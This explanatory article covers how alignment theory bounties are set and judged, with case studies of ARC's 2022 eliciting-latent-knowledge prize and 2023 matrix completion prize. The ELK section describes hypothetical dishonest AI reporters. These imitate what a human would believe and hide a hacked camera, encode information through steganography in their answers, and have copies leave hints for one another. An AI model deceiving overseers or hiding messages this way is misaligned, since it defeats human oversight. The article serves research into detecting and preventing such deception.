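# Judging, partial credit and problem drift in alignment theory bounties

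## How a small prize for an alignment theory problem is set up and judged

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In alignment theory, researchers try to define notions such as honesty or abstraction precisely enough to prove things about them. When they get stuck on a problem that can be stated in a page or two, some of them offer money for the answer. The Alignment Forum, a website where many of them publish, defines a bounty as a payment for accomplishing a one-off task, and adds that people often say "prize" when a competition decides the winner. Posters use the two words interchangeably, but strictly speaking a bounty pays a fixed sum to whoever solves a stated problem, while a contest ranks the entries and pays the best.

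Individual researchers and small organisations post these prizes. *Bounties (closed)*, a list on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's larger sister site, goes back to 2010. Most of the sums in its titles are between $100 and $1,000, but organisations can offer more. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems in *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023), and between $5,000 and $50,000 per proposal in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022). Posters often want more than the answer. ARC described the 2022 offer as partly a way to support people while they learned the problem. ALTER, another alignment research organisation, ran a $50,000 contest, and its organiser said the main reason for holding it was hiring.

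The person who poses the problem usually also decides whether an answer earns the money, partly because few other people know what the result is for. When ARC closed its 2023 offer, it explained in *Matrix completion prize results* how the two problems fitted into its research, but warned that the explanation would probably mean little to anyone without a lot of context on its work. An outside judge could have checked a proof, but would have struggled to say whether half a proof was useful. A small prize may also not justify the effort of finding outside judges. Chris Leong, who offered $1,000 in 2022 for writing on a philosophical question, said he was probably biased because he had written on the topic, but thought the sum too small to justify a search for external judges. Larger contests sometimes use a panel, as ALTER's did for its three finalists, or an automatic score. Even with a scoreboard,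 ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for ARC to award at its own discretion.

### What the posters ask

The most tractable kind of question is a conjecture, a precise mathematical statement that its author believes but nobody has proved. A proof derives the statement from definitions and known results in steps that another person can check. A counterexample is a single case that satisfies the conjecture's conditions but violates its conclusion. For example, "every odd number above 1 is prime" is true for 3, 5 and 7, but 9 is a counterexample.

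ARC's matrix problems were a little more open. ARC would have paid the $5,000 for either an algorithm that runs within a stated time or a proof that no such algorithm exists under some hardness assumption already in the literature. Its 2022 offer was further from a yes-or-no question. It asked for training strategies that would survive every counterexample ARC had described so far, so entries were tested against the current state of an argument rather than a theorem. Paul Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) was more open still, offering $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's own approach to AI safety was doomed, a criterion with no pass mark.

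Leong offered a $1,000 prize for work on a thesis that no entry could have settled. Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, and Leong's thesis was that they make sense only to someone who already reasons with counterfactuals. From 1 January to 2 April 2022, Leong invited posts that engaged with this circularity. Entrants could draw out what it meant for decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), weigh the arguments, review the literature, or just restate existing ideas more clearly. Entries were judged on relevance, so a middling post that tried to engage deeply would probably beat an excellent one that touched on the thesis in passing. If nothing semi-decent arrived, the money would go to an AI safety organisation. People disagreed about what was relevant. One commenter rejected Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor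 who has already acted on a forecast of the player's choice, as a test of decision theories, and felt that nothing written from that position could meet the criterion. Leong had added background on this point after posting, and conceded that it should have been there from the start. A user named tailcalled won with *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, and LessWrong dates the results post to 5 April. The winning entry partly opposed Leong's view, arguing that evolution favours organisms that reason causally whether or not anyone imagines alternatives. This makes part of the justification less circular, though the entry granted that the circularity might return. The comment congratulating the winner does not record a payment. Leong was still working on the question in July, and *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022) credits a post by Stephen Casper with supplying a concrete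 example to think about.

### From posting to payment

A bounty begins with a public post that gives the problem, the prize amount and usually a time limit. ARC kept each matrix problem open for three months or until someone solved it. Most posts also contain at least one judgement clause, which leaves a decision to the author-judge. In 2022, ARC said it would award prizes at its discretion, under rules it called not fully precise.

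Once people start asking questions, the definitions often turn out to be less settled than they looked. In 2025 two overlapping prize offers concerned "natural latents", which are roughly hidden variables that account for what two observed variables have in common. One of the posters told a commenter that the observed variables had to be independent and identically distributed once the hidden one was known. A reader objected that the definition required only independence, so two coins with different but linked biases would qualify, and the poster agreed. Anyone who had relied on the first reply would have been working on a narrower problem than the one the prize covered.

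A restatement is a change to a problem's wording or conditions after it is posted. Many restatements are harmless clarifications, and some are part of the design. In 2022, for example, ARC announced that it might publish counterexamples to ideas it received, and that later entries would have to survive those too. Problem drift occurs when restatements accumulate until people are pursuing or judging a different question from the one first posted.

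Once an answer comes in, the author-judge has to decide how much rigour is enough. In 2023, ARC asked for solutions about as clear and easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. If it could not follow an argument, it would ask for more detail, and it might reject the argument if that did not help. It also reserved the right to raise the standard if it received more than five incorrect proposals. The natural latents posters asked only for the level of rigour in their own earlier posts. That standard is lower, but a solver has to read those posts to know what it is.

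Public discussion makes credit harder to assign. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 offer pointed out that late entrants can read the early entries, so anyone who mainly wants the money does best to wait. The commenter proposed that Christiano also credit people whose entries others had built on. The natural latents posters tried something similar in one of their offers. If several people supplied steps that a final proof needed, the posters might divide the money according to their own judgement of each person's contribution. They hoped this would encourage people to share intermediate results, but a solver who posts a key lemma early has to trust the judges to remember it.

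The hardest decision is whether to judge a submission by the literal question or by its purpose. ARC's two matrix completion problems stood in for a larger project, the search for efficient ways to estimate quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output. A solver can answer the literal question through an accident of wording and teach the author nothing, or fail to answer it and still save the author a year of work. Judging by purpose protects the author from paying for a loophole, but solvers have no access to the author's intentions and cannot tell in advance what will count. Judging by the literal question protects them from that uncertainty.

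The posters of the mathematical offers mostly tied the full sum to a stated condition and allowed a partial award, a smaller payment for work that served the offer's purpose without meeting the condition. ARC would consider partial awards for anything that helped it solve a matrix problem or realise that it should give up. The natural latents posters might pay a fraction for a counterexample, depending on how little hope it left for any similar conjecture. Christiano's contest set essentially no such condition, so he judged entries by how well they served its purpose. He paid $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of teaching an AI system in small pieces to accept correction, $3,000 to Eric Langlois for an intuition about why one step of the scheme would be hard, and $2,000 to a user named William_S for a post that he classed as clarification rather than a new observation.

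Finally, the author announces a ruling and pays. Outsiders can rarely confirm the payment. The Alignment Forum has a tag for bounties that have been paid, but it relies on authors to update the tags on their own posts. Leong was open to having the $1,000 held in escrow, which would at least have shown that the money existed.

### Measuring a nearly right answer

Whoever sets the prize must also decide how large an error is acceptable, which requires some mathematics. The natural latents conjectures are about conditions that hold only approximately, and the people who posted them use three quantities from information theory to measure how far the conditions are from holding exactly. One example introduces all three. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, without knowing which it is, and tosses it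 twice.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and an even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, so before any toss the identity of the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If the first toss comes up heads, the chance that this is the heads-heavy coin rises to 90%, and the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. Tails would make the other coin 90% likely and leave the same uncertainty, so the conditional entropy of the coin given the first toss, H(coin | toss 1), is 0.469 bits. A conditional entropy close to zero means that the second variable nearly determines the first, but 0.469 bits is too far from zero for that.

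Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. After a head on the first toss, the chance of a head on the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That lowers the entropy of the second toss from 1 bit to 0.680, so the two tosses share 0.320 bits. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

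Once the coin is known, the first toss gives no information about the second, so I(toss 1; toss 2 | coin) is exactly 0. The second toss still helps to identify the coin when only the first toss is known, reducing the uncertainty from 0.469 to 0.258 bits, so I(coin; toss 2 | toss 1) is 0.211 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a set of assumed probabilities Q is from the true ones P:

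D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it grows without limit as the probability Q gives to something that really happens approaches zero. Suppose an observer treats the two tosses as separate tosses of a fair coin and gives each of the four results 25%. The true figures are 41% for two heads, 41% for two tails and 9% for each mixed result. The divergence is 0.320 bits, which equals the mutual information between the tosses, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those that would hold if the variables were independent. Conditional mutual information works the same way, with independence assumed once the third variable is known. Posters can therefore state a condition as a KL divergence, and solvers can rewrite it as a conditional mutual information, which one commenter on the natural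 latents offers found much more convenient.

With error measured in bits, a conjecture can state that whenever a variable of one kind exists with error ε, a variable of a stricter kind exists with error not much larger. "Not much larger" is usually made precise with a constant-factor bound, meaning that the new error is at most c × ε, with the same number c in every case. A bound of √ε would be weaker. It allows an error 100 times ε at ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 times ε at ε = 0.000001, and the multiple keeps growing as ε shrinks, so no fixed c covers every case. The natural latents posters said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine and that a much larger bound might be a judgement call. They also wanted bounds that hold for both large and small ε, and they were probably not interested in bounds that don't shrink to zero along with ε.

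The coins show why the size of c matters. A blank label, the same on every draw, carries no information. It can be predicted perfectly from either toss, so its only error is the dependence it leaves between the tosses, which is 0.320 bits in the example and at most 1 bit for two tosses of any coins. A theorem that guarantees some label with an error of at most 1 bit therefore adds nothing for coin tosses, because the blank label already meets that bound. With c = 3, the bound adds something new whenever ε is below a third of a bit. With c = 1,000, it is still a real result, but only when ε is below 0.001 bits. The mathematics doesn't determine where between 3 and 1,000 a bound stops being reasonable, and the posters kept that decision for themselves.

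## The 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge: paying for proposals that needed a new counterexample

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly on facts it has worked out that people cannot check for themselves. ARC had no solution when it opened its 2022 prize, and did not require one to win. It paid for proposals that it could defeat only by assuming something new about the world, so it had to look for a counterexample to each entry before judging it.

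### The diamond and the hacked camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's sensors and defences, often in ways too complicated for a person to follow. At its core, a predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage of the diamond on its pedestal looks just as good if the diamond is gone and someone has hacked the camera.

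To forecast the hacked footage correctly, the predictor must account for the hack somewhere in its calculations. This information about the hack is the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name. ARC wanted to add a second component, the reporter, that would read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The reporter learns from examples, and people can mark its answers reliably only in cases they understand. Two very different reporters would get full marks on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and answers from that. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, so the marked examples don't favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. When a hack is too subtle for anyone to notice, the direct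 translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

ARC looked for a solution through a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a dishonest reporter. The builder might reward simple reporters because simulating a person seems complicated. In an example from the contest's comment thread, the breaker imagines a predictor that represents the world as billions of particles. Finding the diamond among them could take a more complicated program than imitating a person, and the reward for simplicity would then select the human simulator.

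The builder might instead ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then mark the reporter's answers. The operator knows which tricks the observers missed, so a reporter that imitates an observer would lose marks. Christiano and colleagues counter with a reporter that imitates a far more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter does as well in training as an honest one, but still fails to report a hack that relies on physics no human understands.

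Each strategy is in effect a conjecture that training in this way always produces an honest reporter, and the breaker's world is a counterexample. The failure has to be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly but gives a plainly wrong answer. The world need not be likely. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a scenario in which an AI system secretly builds an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes. The fakes pass almost any test, and if someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound and the yolk. The post claims only that such failures are possible, and the builder has to show that they are not.

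ARC set the standard this high because it feared that a method that worked for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. But the standard makes counterexamples hard to check. Anyone can confirm that 9 is odd and not prime, but whether a story about tiny machines defeats a training strategy depends on whether the reader finds it coherent, and in the contest ARC made that judgment.

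### What a proposal had to survive

The contest opened in the first week of January 2022. ARC listed nine features of a possible world that had defeated earlier strategies. In that world, for example, translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones can be arbitrarily complicated, and the system can sometimes predict what a person will believe before it has worked out the truth. An entry had to cope with a world that had all nine features, or argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

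ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal it thought cleared this bar. Entrants did not have to beat one another, so in that respect the offer was closer to a bounty than to a contest. To earn $50,000, a proposal had to be one ARC had not considered, and it had to either seem promising enough or require a new idea to break. ARC promised amounts between these for promising ideas it already knew, proposals that came with a new counterexample, and entries that clarified some other part of the problem.

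ARC designed the contest so that qualifying would get harder over time. On opening day it awarded $11,000 for existing proposals: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It also added the relevant counterexamples to the list, so newcomers who had the same ideas independently would no longer qualify with them. ARC could add more counterexamples during the contest if several entries shared an idea, so a proposal that could have won $5,000 one week could be ineligible the next.

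The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not seem to have used this power after opening day, so the published list appears to have stayed the same. The comment thread contains no such notice, and ARC asked entrants to keep their submissions private until the deadline. ARC said in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that summaries and counterexamples would follow after the deadline. The rules did keep changing in smaller ways as people asked questions.

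One change made the contest easier. An entrant pointed out that a capable system might notice that its answers were being compared with those of other copies, and leave hints for the copies in the environment. ARC agreed that in the worst case this would break every proposal in its own document. But it left the problem off the list and told the entrant that a proposal with no other known weakness would definitely win $50,000. It wrote that deciding which counterexamples to tackle first was "a complicated aesthetic judgment". ARC had good reasons to set this one aside, since it belonged to a separate line of research, but an entrant who had not read that exchange could have spent weeks on it.

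Other answers explained conditions that were easy to miss. One entrant proposed training the predictor itself to use human concepts. This failed because ARC wanted a method that needed little more compute than building the same system without safeguards, and a predictor restricted to human concepts might predict much worse. When somebody asked why that objection did not rule out every proposal, ARC answered that changes to the reporter add little compute. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, then doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110% of the predictor's compute to 120%. ARC also said it would accept a strategy that relied on chance and failed with a small probability, provided that the probability was small in every possible world.

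A harder question was how much a breaker could assume. One entrant suggested testing the reporter against a weak evaluator and then against stronger ones, and punishing it severely for every deception. The reply was that the reporter might learn to imitate the strongest evaluator. The entrant objected that the reporter never sees that evaluator's answers. The answer was that in a worst-case game the breaker can just say that the reporter happens to have this ability, and the builder must give a compelling argument that training would not produce it. The entrant wrote, "It's your game, you get to make the rules," and moved on to another proposal.

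ARC both tried to break the entries and judged them. An entry missed the bar if ARC found a way to defeat it using the nine listed features, so a flawed entry could earn $5,000 if ARC overlooked the way to defeat it. ARC reduced the risk for entrants by inviting them to email a rough outline, and it promised to try to answer on a scale from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". It also warned that it would set a higher bar for ideas that involved judging a reporter only by its behaviour, without considering its internal workings.

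### Simple and harder steganography

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its rulings in *ELK prize results* in March 2022. The largest group of prize-winning proposals started from a weakness of the human simulator. If two situations produce identical footage, but the diamond is present in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator gives the same answers in both and the direct translator does not. A builder could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers by picking at random among stories a person would find believable. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

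A better version rewards answers that are useful to a second AI system. In the most common form, the second system tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help with this, but random stories should not, at least if the second system has limited computing power.

The first way to break this is simple steganography, hiding a message in innocent-looking text. The reporter keeps giving the answers a deceived person would give, but varies the wording. If it has eight interchangeable ways to say that the diamond is safe, each answer can carry three bits, and a hundred answers can carry 300 bits about the predictor's state. The second system gets its information, and the person still hears that the diamond is safe. The reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions on which a person has no firm opinion. ARC believed that such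 channels are essentially always available, so the breaker was not making a substantive assumption. Proposals that failed at this point received only an honourable mention.

Some entrants anticipated this and removed the variation in wording, or allowed only a small set of possible answers, and required the answers to be consistent with one another so that the reporter could not make each one up separately. A dishonest reporter would then have to hide its message in its choice of an entire believable story about the world. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently, but it could imagine worlds with enough details left open to make it possible. An extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which has no bearing on any other answer. An entrant could exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but if tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant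 details open, including whether any tampering took place. ARC counted the existence of enough open details as a substantive additional assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced ARC to make it.

For an entrant, the difference between the two outcomes was at least $4,000. The ruling fits the original wording fairly well. The test was whether the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case, and it is already well known that people can phrase an answer in several ways. But the rules did not mention "substantive" assumptions, and neither kind of steganography was on the list of nine features, so an entrant could not know how large an assumption had to be before it counted as new. The $1,000 mention was also new, and worked as a partial award below the $5,000 minimum that ARC had advertised.

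ARC found another group of entries harder to classify. The human simulator depends on what the camera shows, while the direct translator depends on the earlier calculations that led to the footage. The ELK report had already considered penalising reporters that relied on the later calculations, but rejected the idea because a system can sometimes predict a person's belief before it works out the truth. Several entrants instead proposed penalising reporters for the number of internal values they used. This fails because predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer values than working out what is true.

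ARC wrote that the two counterexamples have "identical structure", although they are not technically the same, and called the case for a prize a little ambiguous. The entrants' strategy fails for a reason that was not on the list, so they qualify under a literal reading of the rule. But the rule was meant to reward proposals that taught ARC something, and swapping "later" for "more" does not teach it much. ARC mostly avoided the choice, since most of these proposals had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample. It did not say what it decided about the rest.

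Another idea was to train a model to predict human behaviour and penalise reporters that were useful to it. ARC countered with a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that no other model could use it. Scrambled simulators were not on the list, yet these proposals received honourable mentions rather than prizes. ARC did not explain why, but the reason is presumably that the list already allowed a human simulator to be simpler than a direct translator by any margin, so a scrambled one could still be simpler.

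ARC named only Sam Marks under the idea of requiring continuous answers. For example, a thief might hide the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames. Almost nothing in the vault has changed from the previous attempt, so the direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty for abrupt changes should therefore favour honesty. ARC replied that the predictor's internal state may not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would change the state only slightly but change its meaning greatly.

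### Awards, exclusions and shared credit

By 14 January, ARC had received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and it awarded $70,000 for them in the first round. Marks received the largest sum, $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and an entrant known as P each received $10,000, and Maria Shakhova received $5,000. Jacob Hilton received $10,000 alone and $5,000 jointly with Holly Mandel. ARC reported eight winners but listed seven names, so it may have counted Hilton twice.

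ARC received 197 proposals over the whole contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, so most were much nearer $5,000 than $20,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC said that some submissions contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It said it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. Its posts announce the awards but do not record the payments.

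Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 in the first round, more than anyone except Marks, but ARC ruled him ineligible because he was on its board. He had also commented on a draft of the ELK report and publicly encouraged people to enter. The exclusion meant that ARC didn't pay an insider, and publishing the sum anyway showed others how ARC valued the work. But excluding him could not remove the advantage of having discussed the problem with the judges before the contest began.

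Dalrymple raised a different question about fairness in a comment on the first-round results, estimating that the idea behind the $5,000 retroactive prize would have been about half as likely without an earlier comment by Viteri. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, turns that estimate into shares by giving each contributor the average of what they add across every order in which they could have arrived. The finished idea counts as 1. If Dalrymple comes first, Dalrymple adds 0.5 and Viteri's comment adds the other 0.5. If Viteri comes first, the comment adds 0, because it produces no proposal alone, and Dalrymple then adds 1. The averages are 0.75 for Dalrymple and 0.25 for Viteri.

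Dalrymple therefore suggested that ARC transfer a quarter of the prize, or $1,250, to Viteri, and believed that ARC had done so. The method's accuracy depends on the estimate used. If Dalrymple had estimated an 80% chance of having the idea alone, Viteri's share would have been 10%. The method also relied on the winner volunteering the information, because the contest rules didn't cover dividing a prize among people who had influenced one another.

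### What entrants got for their work

The best argument for the contest is that it made a very hard problem approachable. Karnofsky, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), argued that entrants only had to make one plausible move in a game, with several worked examples to imitate, and that it didn't matter if ARC eventually found a counterexample. Alignment theorists have few ways to tell whether an insight is important, so they can spend years on work that leads nowhere. Under ARC's method, an idea counts as failed as soon as anyone thinks of a way it could fail, so researchers can go through many ideas quickly.

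The method also suited ARC's wish to support people while they learned the problem. A prize for a full solution would probably have paid nobody, but ARC rewarded 56 proposals, all with known flaws. It encouraged people to ask "dumb" questions in public, and they asked many. One retroactive winner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award was an incentive to try harder, then disputed ARC's counterexample. Another participant reported after the first round that they had spent much of their time on apparent dead ends but had also learned some basics of modern machine learning.

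Karnofsky expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and nearly everyone to find the work difficult and confusing. The 141 proposals that won nothing took a lot of unpaid effort. Some of it was duplicated because entrants could not see one another's work. ARC listed 15 individuals and a team of three under the idea of making the reporter useful to a second AI system. Secrecy kept latecomers from copying early entries, but also from learning that others had already had the same idea.

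Rejected entrants did not always learn what was wrong with their proposals. One posted an account of a losing proposal, which was to train a human simulator deliberately and then penalise the real reporter for resembling it. The entrant knew of one counterexample but could only guess whether ARC rejected the proposal because that counterexample was too obvious, because it was too close to one on the list, or because somebody else had thought of the idea first. The reason mattered because, under the published rules, a proposal defeated by a listed counterexample did not qualify, while an unoriginal one could still earn $5,000.

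ARC was also short of people. Karnofsky described it as consisting of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and when ARC extended the contest in January, it said that "Mark" had been handling all the reviews. An entrant had complained that ARC's right to close early made it risky to invest time, so ARC set a deadline of 10 February, which it later moved to 15 February. The results came out about three weeks after that. ARC admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest. It was sure it had made plenty of mistakes, apologised for them, and said it did not have time to correct them.

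That was candid of ARC, and some inconsistency was inevitable with nearly 200 informal arguments to assess. But ARC did not say which half it had judged more strictly, so entrants could not tell whether the difference had hurt them. Allowing appeals only for the entries closest to the cutoff would have taken much less work than judging everything again. ARC's next prize, on the matrix completion problems, was for an algorithm or a proof, and a later contest was scored automatically, so both depended less on this kind of judgement.

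Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and that ARC worried about good candidates ruling themselves out. Mistakes therefore mattered more, since a rejection could easily have led someone new to the field to do that. ARC did warn that failing to win was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, because many interesting submissions had not met the condition for a prize.

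## The 2023 matrix completion prize: a weakened question and three partial awards

On 3 May 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about square matrices with many missing entries. An algorithm or a proof is easier to check than an ELK proposal, but ARC still changed the questions while the prize was open. The first change concerned a detail, and the second concerned how much precision ARC could reasonably ask for.

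### Filling in a matrix

Both questions concern positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices. A symmetric matrix M is PSD if xᵀMx is at least zero for every vector x, or equivalently if M has no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line.) Geometrically, M is PSD exactly when each row can be assigned an arrow so that the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of arrows i and j. If all the arrows have length 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and every other entry is the cosine of the angle between its two arrows.

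A completion fills in the missing entries so that the whole matrix is PSD. For example:

```
1     0.9   ?
0.9   1     0.9
?     0.9   1
```

A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26°, so the first and third arrows are at most 52° apart, and the missing entry can be anything from 0.62 to 1. Zero would not work because it would put the two arrows at right angles and make the lowest eigenvalue −0.27.

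Some matrices have no completion. Suppose four arrows have a cosine of 0.9 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, but −0.9 between the first and fourth. The first three values mean that the first and fourth arrows are at most 78° apart, but the last requires them to be 154° apart. Each value is possible on its own, so an algorithm can find the conflict only by checking the whole loop.

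Question 1 gives the solver m entries of an n × n matrix, including every diagonal entry, and asks for an algorithm that decides in time Õ(nm) whether the matrix has a real, symmetric PSD completion. Question 2 gives the solver all of an n × n matrix A and m entries of AAᵀ, where m is at least proportional to n. The algorithm must find a PSD matrix that matches AAᵀ in those entries, also in time Õ(nm). A completion certainly exists, because AAᵀ, the table of dot products of A's rows, is itself one. The difficulty is finding one without computing the whole table.

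Time Õ(nm) means that the number of basic operations grows no faster than n times m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and the solver knows ten entries in each row, m is 100,000 and nm is a billion. Multiplying two full matrices of that size by the schoolbook method takes n³ operations, or a trillion. Each entry of AAᵀ takes about n operations, so in Question 2 ARC asked for a completion in roughly the time needed to compute the listed entries alone. Christiano said in the comments on ARC's post that known methods could decide Question 1 in √m times as long as a full matrix multiplication, or about 316 trillion operations in this example. He guessed that most researchers would expect the √m factor to be avoidable, but thought that taking less time than a full multiplication would need something fundamentally different.

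Question 2 is hard because of the diagonal. After the prize closed, one commenter pointed out that the problem is easy if the diagonal doesn't have to match. For each listed entry, the solver takes the four entries of AAᵀ that belong to that pair of rows, places them in a matrix of zeros, and then adds all these matrices together. The sum is PSD and correct off the diagonal, but it counts some diagonal entries more than once. In the 3-by-3 example, the middle entry comes out as 2 instead of 1.

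A negative answer, or lower bound, would have earned the same $5,000. For Question 1, ARC would also accept a proof that the task was at least as hard as multiplying full matrices or testing whether a full matrix is PSD. Read literally, the second condition is trivial, since a full matrix is the case where m = n². But nm is then n³, which is enough time for the ordinary test, so ARC evidently wanted a proof that covered matrices with few known entries.

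### The missing diagonal and a withdrawn claim

Question 1 did not originally include the assumption that the diagonal entries were known. When a commenter asked whether solvers could assume this, Christiano replied that they could. If a diagonal entry was missing, the solver could make it enormous, effectively removing that row and column from the problem.

Another commenter produced a counterexample, a 2-by-2 matrix with an unknown first diagonal entry, a second diagonal entry of 0, and 1s elsewhere. Removing the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is PSD, but no value of the unknown entry makes the original matrix PSD. Christiano proposed dealing with the zeros first. Jacob Hilton, who had won money in the ELK contest, then gave a 3-by-3 example with no zeros:

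```
?   1   2
1   1   1
2   1   1
```

Removing the first row and column leaves a block of 1s, which is PSD, but again no value works for the question mark. Hilton added that a large enough value would come close to working. With 1,000, the lowest eigenvalue is about −0.0005, and ARC had said it would tolerate eigenvalues down to −ε for a small constant ε. Christiano changed the problem statement so that the diagonal was always given, which removed some odd cases without changing the problem's difficulty.

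Another commenter claimed that Question 1 was very likely NP-hard, which would mean that it has no fast algorithm unless many other hard problems have one too. The commenter relied on *Complexity of the positive semidefinite matrix completion problem with a rank constraint*, by Eisenberg-Nagy, Laurent and Varvitsiotis (2012), which proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a completion of rank at most k exists, for any fixed k of 2 or more. Geometrically, the arrows must fit into a space of k dimensions. In ARC's question, the arrows could use all n dimensions, and the commenter withdrew the claim after reading the proof more closely.

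Laurent (2000) noted in *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems* that nobody knew whether the exact problem was even in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. ARC avoided that difficulty by allowing an error of ε, but it then had to specify how the running time could depend on ε.

### How much precision to ask for

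ARC's answer was the tilde in Õ(nm), which hides powers of logarithms, including the logarithm of 1/ε, so the running time could grow only very slowly as the precision improved. With a polynomial dependence, the time grows as a power of 1/ε. The table compares the two for the example above, on a computer that does a billion operations a second.

| ε | Time if nm × log₂(1/ε) | Time if nm/ε |
|---|---|---|
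| 0.001 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 0.000001 | 20 seconds | 12 days |
| 0.000000001 | 30 seconds | 32 years |

Jacob Stavrianos, in a comment based on joint work with Som Bagchi, argued that the logarithmic version was probably out of reach. They considered the matrix with every gap filled with zero. To find out whether it is PSD, an algorithm needs the sign of its lowest eigenvalue, and adding a suitable multiple of the identity matrix turns this into a search for a largest eigenvalue. The usual method is to multiply a vector by the matrix many times, until the largest eigenvalue dominates. Each multiplication is fast because most of the entries are zero, but distinguishing an eigenvalue of 1 from one of 0.999 in this way takes about 1,000 multiplications. Squaring the matrix repeatedly reaches the 1,024th power in ten steps, but the zeros soon disappear, and each squaring then takes as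 much computation as multiplying full matrices.

Stavrianos said that this suggested the difficulty but didn't prove it. A matrix can fail when filled with zeros and still have a completion, as the 3-by-3 example does, and the failure of two methods doesn't rule out a third. Stavrianos added that Christiano had seemed willing, in discussion, to accept a polynomial dependence if the algorithm still ran in time nm in typical cases.

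Christiano then changed the offer in a comment. He now strongly suspected that the logarithmic version of Question 1 was not solvable. ARC would instead award a prize for an algorithm that ran in time O(nm/ε) and distinguished matrices with no completion from those with a completion whose lowest eigenvalue was at least ε times its highest. Lower bounds remained eligible. The prize would stay open until the end of September, nearly two months past the original three-month period, but Christiano didn't expect any new submission to win and recommended that nobody start work on the problem.

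In the 3-by-3 example, filling the gap with 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8, a ratio of about 0.036, so an algorithm run with ε = 0.01 would have to answer "yes". If the known 0.9 entries were 1 instead, the only completion would be all 1s, with a lowest eigenvalue of zero, and either answer would be acceptable. The original question allowed a "yes" when a matrix narrowly missed having a completion, while the new one allowed a "no" when it narrowly had one. This change matters little compared with the longer running time allowed, because adding a small amount to every diagonal entry converts one form into the other, apart from scale.

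Christiano's advice was honest and probably saved some people wasted work. But he did not say in the comment whether the weaker version would earn the full $5,000, and he offered no weaker version of Question 2. The comment was easy to miss, since ARC was also taking questions on MathOverflow, on Facebook and by email. ARC's page for the prize still gives the logarithmic version, and does not mention the weaker one or the closing date.

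### Three awards of $500

ARC announced on 20 December 2023 that it had received several useful submissions but no complete solution. It made three partial awards of $500 each. The first went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper, and the second to Bagchi and Stavrianos for their analysis. Shalev Ben-David received the third for reducing the problem to computing the γ₂ norm, which measures how well a matrix can be written as the product of a matrix with short rows and a matrix with short columns. A fast enough way to compute the norm would therefore solve ARC's problem, but the existing polynomial-time methods are too slow to run in time nm.

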